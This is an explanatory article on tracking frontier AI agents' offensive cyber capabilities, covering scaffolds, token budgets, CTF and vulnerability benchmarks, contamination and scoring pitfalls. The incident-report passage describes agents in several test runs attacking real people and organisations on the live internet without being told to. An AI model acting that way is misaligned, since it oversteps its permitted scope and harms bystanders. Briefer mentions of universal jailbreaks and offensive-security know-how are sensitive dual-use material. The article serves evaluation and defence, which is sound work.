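# Tracking the cyber capabilities of frontier AI agents over time

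## What is tracked, by whom and why

An AI system's cyber capabilities are its abilities to find, exploit and fix weaknesses in computer systems. Since about 2023, AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers have tracked these abilities by setting successive AI models the same security tasks and comparing the results. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated company network to date. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and wrote that it was solved the first time it was used.

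### What a cyber agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can explain how an attack works but cannot carry one out, because it cannot run commands. Engineers therefore put it inside a scaffold, which is software that connects the model to tools, records what has happened so far and calls the model again after every step. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. In its early tests, in 2024, AISI used a scaffold with a Python interpreter, a command line and a way to edit files.

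A run starts when the tester gives the agent a goal. The model replies with a command, for instance one that lists the services running on a machine. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads before choosing its next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget. Testers count the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In one experiment for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The two figures give an idea of the scale, but they do not show a trend because the tasks were different.

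A cyber score depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, without changing the model, its success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

### Flaws, exercises and protections

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists and even an owner who installs every update promptly is exposed. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that nearly every large developer treats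 the discovery of zero-day exploits as a warning sign in its risk policy.

Many tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which security practitioners have long used for training and competition. The solver has to exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. Each task has a fixed flag, so a program can check the answer.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where the agent must chain many steps together. AISI describes its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a sequence of attacks, starting from the intruder's first access. Zero Energy was unusual in having no planted route. AISI's ranges have also had no human defenders trying to stop the attack.

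Safeguards are measures a developer takes to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its outputs and monitoring accounts. Testers usually switch them off when measuring a model's capabilities, and test the safeguards separately. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get round the refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Results with safeguards off still matter because, by late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested.

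Developers can rely on far fewer safeguards with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and run the model without monitoring, and the developer cannot patch copies on other people's machines. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Measurements of today's best closed model therefore roughly indicate what people may be able to run without any supervision within a year. However, AISI cautioned that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

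### Capability, propensity and harm

Most numbers in this field measure capability, which is what a model can do when a tester asks it to and has removed its safeguards. Capability is easily confused with two other quantities.

Propensity is what a model does without anyone asking. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, without being told to. The proportion, about 8%, pools several models and comes from deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so it cannot serve as a rate for products in ordinary use. Scores on the challenge would not have revealed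 this behaviour, because a capability test records whether the agent solved the task, not whether it attacked a bystander on the way.

Realised harm is harm to actual victims. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Emma Woollacott reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Such counts depend on victims noticing an attack, recognising that AI played a part and reporting it, so a rise may partly reflect more attentive victims.

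Harm does not always rise with capability. AISI's researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, pointed out that an attacker who wants to use a frontier model has to get past its safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the target network, and then evade or outpace its defenders. Capability can therefore increase for a while with little visible damage. Attacks can also multiply without any advance at the frontier, because an existing model reaches more people. The UK government's announcement of the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the same distinction between capability and harm, describing the findings as results of controlled tests and not as an assessment of current real-world risk.

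### One test, or the same test many times

Developers usually test a model before releasing it, and the result informs a decision about that model. A measurement program repeats the test on successive models, which makes it possible to identify a trend.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On FrontierCyber, a suite that uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top "elite" class. On a second suite, which requires a complete attack from planning to recovery after setbacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, GPT-6 Astra's would mean little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. The difficulty labels do not match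 the models' results very well, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. The gain from one model to the next is still meaningful because both attempted the same tasks.

AISI has the longest government series of evaluations. It began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 of them by the time of its trends report, normally running each task ten times per model. At the end of 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, AISI put the figure at 50%.

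Repeating tests also helps show whether a jump is peculiar to one company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges. GPT-5.5 later became the second, and AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Failures are also useful. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, which is good evidence that the range was not trivial.

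### Who measures, and with what access

Developers see the most because they hold every checkpoint (a saved version of a model; several may exist under one name), can switch off the safeguards, and can test before anyone outside knows the model exists. OpenAI, for example, described an evaluation of its models' behaviour that can block even internal use, and pre-release jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders.

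AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers give it models before launch and, for capability tests, versions without the usual cyber safeguards. The UK government says AISI's testing team is the largest of any state-backed AI body. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff includes former employees of OpenAI and Google, and that other countries have begun to treat it as an example to follow. For its harder ranges, AISI consults the NCSC, whose specialists know how real networks are attacked and defended. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI has tested models that US developers supplied by agreement, as well as Chinese open-weight models, which it could test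 without an agreement.

Contractors such as Irregular work with whatever access the client provides. That access can be as deep as AISI's, but the client pays for the work.

Independent research groups include Lyptus Research; RAND, the American policy research organisation; and METR, a non-profit that developed the method of expressing a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Without a special arrangement, these groups have to use the public version of a closed model. If that version refuses a task, its score is lower for a reason unrelated to skill.

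Academic researchers mostly contribute the tests. They publish sets of tasks, known as benchmarks, and the software to run them, so that anyone can repeat the measurement. AISI's 2024 tests, for example, used tools for CTF problems that Shao and colleagues had published that year. But developers train models on vast amounts of public text, which may include a published task and its solution. AISI therefore had its experts write ten private CTF tasks. This ensured that no model had been trained on them, but outsiders could not inspect or rerun them.

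### What the measurements are for

Developers need tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether and how to release it. Their published policies name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, and developers cannot apply these thresholds without tests.

One reason to track these capabilities is to warn defenders. On the day of the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged that the advice was familiar but argued that it had become urgent. He also said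 the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find flaws before attackers do. In a two-week exercise, AISI teams used several frontier models to search a copy of the institute's own research platform, and found and fixed a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Governments want to know what AI agents will be able to do next, but the record of predicting this is mixed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction proved wrong within the year. AISI warned readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast, but politicians still use the figures to look ahead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on AISI's research when he told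 a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point", ITPro reported. That research had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, and later in under five. Governments seem to have no alternative to such figures, but a fitted trend may not continue.

Outside measurements help check developers' claims. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. AISI then ran its own tests of the model and advised organisations to attend to basic security (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Independent tests like this can confirm that a model is unusually strong, but verifying a count of thousands would require someone to go through the bugs.

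### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that tests its own model chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges whether the model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, concedes that terms such as "significant" uplift (the improvement in what a person achieves with AI help) leave room for subjective judgment, which makes results hard to compare between companies. A company may have commercial reasons to want either a high or a low score. A high score may be good publicity, but it may also oblige the company to delay a release or pay for more protection. A company can get a low score without misreporting anything if it puts little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, by using a plain scaffold or a small token budget.

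Outside testers reduce this problem but do not remove it, because developers largely choose whether to give them access to unreleased models. The developer also decides which checkpoint they get, for how long and with which safeguards removed. Testers who want future access have some reason to avoid conflict with the developer, whether or not that changes what they publish. AISI wrote its trends report to show general trends, not to compare particular models or developers, so the report is of limited use as a check on any one company. The Zero Energy results name the models tested, but all three came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, the results provide no evidence on whether OpenAI is ahead.

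Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. When access is voluntary, a developer that declines a test leaves a gap in the series, and the public cannot tell whether the missing score would have been high or low.

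## Choosing the tasks, and how scores on them have risen

A test measures how well an agent does on the tasks chosen for it. Testers usually choose tasks by threat modelling, which means working out who might use a model to attack what, what steps they would take, and which steps the model would help with most.

### From an attacker to a list of skills

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers choose which skills to test. They begin with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and look at past cases such as the NotPetya malware. They then write a scenario that names the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage, and break the attack into successive steps, known as the kill chain. Standard catalogues of attackers' methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK, help them avoid missing a step. They also state what they assume about the attacker's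 skill, tools and resources, because a step that is too hard for a novice may be routine for a state intelligence service. Finally, they look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back today and that a model might make easier, and test the skills needed at those steps.

Suppose a small criminal group wants to extort money from a hospital. It has to find hospital systems that are reachable from the internet, break into one, reach the machines that hold patient records and encrypt those records. If the group can buy encryption software but has no way in, it gains little from a model that writes malware and a lot from one that exploits web applications. A tester worried about this scenario would concentrate on exploitation, while one worried about espionage might care more about whether the agent can stay unnoticed for months.

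The Forum lists six groups of skills that developers test: gathering information about a target, deceiving people into giving access, writing malicious code, discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, using standard security tools, and operating inside networks. The best-known public benchmarks focus on discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. One likely reason is that a program can check whether an exploit worked, whereas a phishing email succeeds only if it fools a person. According to the Forum, the threat models in company policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

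### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 CTF tasks for *Cybench* from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The agent gets a description of the task, some files and a command line on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. Many tasks also include a server to attack. In one of them, the agent can read the code of a login page, but its copy contains a dummy flag. The real flag is only on the server, so the agent has to make the attack work there to get the point.

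A program gives the agent 1 if it submits the right flag or if the flag appears in the output of its commands, and 0 otherwise. Because every agent might score 0 on a hard task, Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into subtasks with their own questions, such as which file contains the flaw. They measured a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When they tested eight models in 2024 without the subtasks' guidance, none solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

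CTF tasks leave out much of the uncertainty of a real attack. The agent knows that a flaw exists, has fairly little material to search, and has been told exactly what to look for. Each task also typically tests a single skill, so a high score does not show that an agent can combine skills over a long operation. Cyber ranges test that more directly.

### Known vulnerabilities in real software

A more realistic kind of task uses flaws already found in real programs. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 from the US government's vulnerability database, where each flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. All 40 are in free, open-source web applications and have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10.

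The agent receives the address of a running copy of the application and a list of eight goals, and it succeeds if it reaches any one of them. The goals include reading protected files, changing the database, logging in as administrator and making the site stop responding. In the zero-day setting, the agent has to find the flaw itself, while in the one-day setting it also gets the public description of the flaw, as an attacker would shortly after disclosure. A grading program runs alongside the application and checks whether the agent reached a goal, for instance by calculating a checksum of a database table to see whether the agent altered it. In the original tests, published in March 2025, a team of agents had the highest success rate, 13%, in the one-day setting with five attempts per task.

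Building such tasks is slow. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up and reproduce each flaw. Automatic grading can also go wrong. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that auditors later found problems with CVE-Bench's original scoring. Version 2.0 corrected these, and version 2.1.0 changed one of the success criteria.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) automated most of the task construction for *CyberGym*, which has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records any inputs that reveal a vulnerability. In the main version of the test, the agent receives a runnable copy of the program from before the flaw was patched, its source code (typically almost 400,000 lines) and a description of the flaw in about 24 words. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

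The testers compile each program with sanitizers, built-in checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. They then run the agent's input on the program before and after the patch, and the agent succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes. If the patched version also crashes, either the agent has hit a different flaw or the patch was incomplete. Wang and colleagues investigated such crashes and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete patches. They replaced the incomplete patches in the benchmark, because an agent could otherwise have failed a task despite giving a correct answer.

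GPT-5 achieved the best result in the original CyberGym tests, 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. The description of each flaw is a large hint. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with it and 3.5% without it, so a score on the main version measures the ability to reproduce flaws more than the ability to find them. CyberGym is also limited to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and leaves out flaws in a program's logic or cryptography. An input that crashes a program also does not give an attacker control of it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 vulnerabilities, also covers discovery and patching.

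### Unplanted flaws in defended systems

The most realistic of these tests, Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, has no known answer. The agent faces a real phone, database or online service with its normal defences in place. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the agent isn't told where to look. For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system, the goal, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget. In one challenge, the agent starts inside an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and must get a file from the Downloads folder.

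Scoring is still partly automatic, because the system reveals a hidden flag only when the agent reaches the goal. Irregular also leaves markers that show partial progress. For example, it installs an app with an unusual name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way of learning which other apps are on the phone, so if the name turns up in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past one of the phone's protections. Experts interpret the less clear cases.

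This realism makes a task's difficulty uncertain. Irregular estimates it in advance from factors such as how many flaws an agent will probably need to combine and how closely researchers have already examined the code. These estimates can be rough, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results showed. A failure is also harder to interpret than in a CTF, because the task may have no solution. The suite does not yet test whether an agent can avoid setting off alarms, although Irregular has suggested adding this.

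Real systems also change. Once a vendor discloses a flaw, a task that tested whether a model could find it instead tests whether the model can exploit a publicly known flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only when it runs them at the same time and on the same snapshot, a fixed version of the whole suite. Even a snapshot may become easier within months as flaws and techniques become public. The most realistic tasks are therefore the least suitable for a series spanning several years, and the longest series use more artificial tasks that stay the same.

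### Contamination and private tasks

Public tasks that don't change have a different problem, known as contamination. A model may have seen the answers in training, because competitors publish solutions to CTF puzzles and vendors publish patches and vulnerability reports. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing recent competitions. Almost half their tasks came out after the end of 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the models they tested. This protection was temporary, because any model trained later could have seen the solutions. Maintainers have since lowered some older models' Cybench scores to account for contamination.

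It is uncertain how much contamination raises scores. Wang and colleagues compared four models on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. Three did about equally well on both sets. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% on the older tasks to 5.6% on the newer ones. The drop was not statistically significant, but GPT-4.1 succeeded on only eight of the 142 newer tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

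*CheckerBench* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which agents write programs that scan code for a type of flaw. The researchers reworded 100 tasks and then also replaced identifiers, such as function names, without changing the meaning. With the names replaced, Claude Opus 4.8 could give the exact CVE number for 1% of the flaws instead of 10%, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of flaws it could identify by CVE number fell from 8% to 1%, and its success rate fell by two points. Remembering the flaws therefore seems to have helped the agents only a little. Memory could help more in CTF tasks, where a published solution may contain every step.

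Private tasks avoid most of this. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a set that the company wrote and keeps secret. Leading models scored close to zero on its hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Scores on Cybench, whose tasks are public, rose steeply in the same half-year. Memorising public tasks would not have improved scores on the secret ones, so the simultaneous rise is good evidence of a real gain in ability. However, part of the gain came from better scaffolds, and Irregular's figures are averages over a changing group of models.

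When tasks are kept private, outsiders cannot see whether a task was broken, whether it deserved its "hard" label, or whether the grader accepted a wrong answer. Auditors could find the problems in CVE-Bench because it was public. Using both public and private tasks seems the best available compromise, since each makes up for a weakness of the other.

### How far the scores have risen

The table gives an earlier and a later score for each of five sets of tasks. The scores for OpenAI's CTF tasks come from its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

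| Tasks | Earlier score | Later score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10% (early 2024) | 82% (November 2025) | Irregular |
| AISI, apprentice level | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (late 2025) | AISI |
| OpenAI's CTF tasks | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025) | OpenAI |
| Irregular's private hard tasks | near 0% (until mid-2025) | about 60% (late 2025) | Irregular |
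| CVE-Bench | 13% (March 2025) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) | Zhu and colleagues; *CyberEvolver* |

Scores on all five benchmarks rose steeply, but some pairs of scores are less reliable than others. The 90% on CVE-Bench comes from version 1.0, which had faulty grading. Developers reported some of the Cybench scores themselves, and some cover only a subset of the puzzles.

Most of these figures are now out of date. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every Cybench task (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). However, a digest of Anthropic's technical report on the model, *Section 3*, lists scores of 100% for both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so Mythos may not have been the first. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, and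 it no longer considers Cybench informative enough about leading models.

AISI's tests became harder over the same period. In 2025, a model completed one of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience, for the first time. Digital Watch reports that by spring 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. These scores do not continue the apprentice-level series, because the tasks are different, but they suggest that the 50% figure from late 2025 was soon out of date.

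noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists more recent scores, for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the earlier model had scored 78.5%. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* describes ExploitBench as 20 serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent has to use each one to run code of its own choice.

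On a version of ExploitBench labelled June–August 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored only 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. The label suggests that this version uses newer flaws. If so, the models may have benefited from public information about the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder, but these two scores aren't enough to tell which.

### Why a percentage is a poor ruler

A percentage score depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the model, and adding easy tasks would raise it. The same model can score 39% on one version of a test and 100% on another. Scores from different tests therefore cannot form a single trend line.

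Even on one fixed test, equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability. A rise from 10% to 20% doubles the number of tasks solved, while a rise from 85% to 95% increases it by only 12%. The second gain looks larger when measured by failures, which fall by a ninth in the first case and by two thirds in the second. Statisticians often use the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, which treat successes and failures alike. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25 in the first case and about 3.4 in the second.

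None of these calculations shows how much more capable the model has become, because that depends on how hard the extra tasks were. In Cybench, the longest human time is 747 times the shortest, and the times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If a model solved the tasks strictly in order of human time, each additional ten points, or four tasks, would mean it could solve puzzles that take people about twice as long. On a test of near-identical puzzles, a ten-point gain could reflect almost no increase in capability.

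Models do not solve tasks in a fixed order. On CyberGym, the best model in the main comparison solved 17.9% of the tasks, but the 11 models together solved 27.2%, so some of the weaker models solved tasks that the best one failed. A single percentage does not show which tasks a model solved.

Because scores cannot exceed 100%, benchmarks are least able to distinguish between the most capable models, where measurements matter most. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. The two models therefore looked similar, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

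The same limit weakens part of Meserole's argument that the latest models were on trend rather than a sudden jump. He pointed out that researchers had forecast a score of 87% for early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. But no model could have beaten that forecast by more than 13 points. Going from 80% to 93% also means failing 7 tasks in 100 instead of 20, which is not obviously a small step. Meserole also cited the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI systems had found in real software. Those counts have no upper limit, but they also depend on how much software people search and how much they spend on the search.

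## Testing successive models under comparable conditions

A score depends on the tools, the budget and the number of attempts as well as the model, so testers who want to compare models hold everything but the model constant. To find out how far one model can go, they need a separate run in which it gets the best tools and the largest budget available.

Suppose last year's model solved 30% of a set of tasks with a plain scaffold and 2 million tokens, and this year's solves 60% with a custom scaffold and 50 million. The 60% may be a fair estimate of what the new model can do, and a developer deciding on safeguards needs that estimate. But the 30-point difference is a poor measure of progress, because the older model might have solved 45% with the custom scaffold and larger token budget. Using the old set-up for both models would have made the comparison fair, but it might have underestimated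 the new model, at only 40%.

Even identical conditions can favour one model over another. A scaffold designed for one company's models may work poorly with another's, and a budget that one model never uses up may cut another off halfway through a promising attack.

### AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens

AISI uses a large set of self-contained tasks, which it calls its narrow cyber suite, to estimate models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains that the token cap makes results comparable and keeps them measurable. To locate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough that the model's success rate falls below 80%.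 Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

By then even the cap of 2.5 million tokens hardly lowered the scores. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

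Results under the 2.5-million-token cap don't show what models can do with more tokens. On its cyber ranges AISI allows up to 100 million, forty times as many, and it judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Ranges need a larger budget because they involve many more steps than a single puzzle, but a real attacker would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens on a puzzle either. Because the results depend on the cap as well as the model, AISI states the cap as part of the result. For example, it estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes.

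### What larger budgets bring out

Until late 2025, token caps mattered less, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). Models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular then gave older and newer models much larger budgets on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action. Success rates rose for both groups of models, but more for the newer ones, which made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

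AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, at a little over five points each. Each further gain therefore takes more tokens, since going from 25 to 50 million adds only about as much as going from 1 to 2 million.

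*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by AISI staff, analysed attempts at 71 CTF tasks by a larger set of ten models. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. However, a model counted as still improving if it was gaining as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the curves could have been nearly flat.

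The same researchers found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at what looked like the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had done so at a high score. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had earlier reported gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no levelling off, for models released up to February 2026. It noted that these gains require no technical skill from the person running the model. Anyone who can pay for more tokens can raise the budget, whereas building a better scaffold takes some engineering.

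Spending more does not improve results equally on all tasks. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 paper, found that success rose with spending on Cybench, a test of offensive tasks, but that the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation.

A fixed cap can distort the measured rate of progress as well as the level, and the direction is unclear. If newer models gain more from large budgets, a low cap hides more of their ability and makes progress look slower. But McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models used fewer output tokens on the CTF tasks they solved. If a task takes an older model 4 million tokens and a newer one 2 million, only the newer model solves it under AISI's cap, so the testers record a new ability when the model has only become more efficient. That efficiency is real progress for someone who pays by the token,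 but it does not mean that the model can do harder tasks. On the CTF tasks, newer models both used fewer tokens and solved more tasks, especially hard ones.

### How a larger budget added ten months of progress

Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive tasks, normally with 2 million tokens per task. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens its horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). In doublings, the increase is

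$$\log_2(10.5/3.1) \approx 1.8.$$

The study estimates that the frontier horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the 1.8 doublings Lyptus got without changing the model correspond to about ten months of progress.

With a budget of 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both handled tasks of roughly three hours. Comparing Opus 4.6's result with the 10.5 hours GPT-5.3 Codex reached on a different budget would misleadingly suggest that OpenAI's model could handle tasks more than three times as long.

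However, the 10.5-hour figure is probably too high. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. Keeping the earlier successes was reasonable, because a run that succeeds within 2 million tokens would also have succeeded under a higher cap. But the agent got a fresh start on each failed task as well as a larger budget, and it may have avoided a wrong turn it took the first time.

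The size of this bias depends on how much luck was involved. Suppose that a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and that extra tokens make no difference. If testers rerun each failure once, the measured success rate becomes $1-(1-p)^2$, which is 75% for tasks at the original 50% horizon. The measured 50% horizon would then move to longer tasks, which a single attempt solves only 29% of the time, and the testers would attribute to the extra tokens an improvement that came from trying twice. This is an extreme case because it treats every failure as bad luck, whereas a model that always fails a particular task gains nothing from a second attempt.

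Testers could separate the two effects with a control, by rerunning the same failures with 2 million tokens and counting how many succeed. The paired comparison that *Beyond Success Rate* recommends is better still. Testers take a completed run and work out from its record how it would have scored under a lower budget, so luck affects both scores equally. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower cap, which may be false if it has information about its remaining budget.

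The result is good evidence that the researchers had underestimated GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder reported that they also took it as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress. But if a larger budget lengthened every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. The estimated rate is too low only if newer models gain more from the larger budget than older ones, and rerunning one model cannot establish that. AISI and Irregular's experiment is better evidence because it included older models.

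### Telling a better scaffold from a better model

A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex was strong at particular techniques but unreliable at combining them over a long operation. It cautioned that other scaffolds and elicitation methods might be needed to find the model's upper limit. A scaffold with better memory might well help with this kind of failure, so the result is weak evidence that the model itself could not carry out a long operation.

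The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an improvement in its scaffold. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold, which raised one model's success rate by nearly ten points. If AISI had made that change just before testing a new model, the gain would have looked like progress between models. Larger budgets make this mistake more likely because they often require a new scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a very long run needs some way to shorten its record. AISI used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. If testers introduce compaction along with a new model and don't retest the old model with it, they cannot tell which change helped.

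They can separate the two by retesting the old model with the new scaffold and, ideally, the new model with the old scaffold. The table uses the invented numbers from the start of this section, with the larger budget counted as part of the new set-up.

| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 40% | 60% |

The new model scores 10 points higher than the old one with the old set-up and 15 points higher with the new set-up. The new set-up adds 15 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new one's. There is no single correct way to divide the total gain of 30 points between the model and the set-up, because the new model also makes better use of the tools. AISI had this problem in its work with Irregular. Older and newer models had the same type of scaffold, which suggested that the ability to use a long budget depends on the model, but AISI could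 not say precisely how much the model and the scaffold each contributed.

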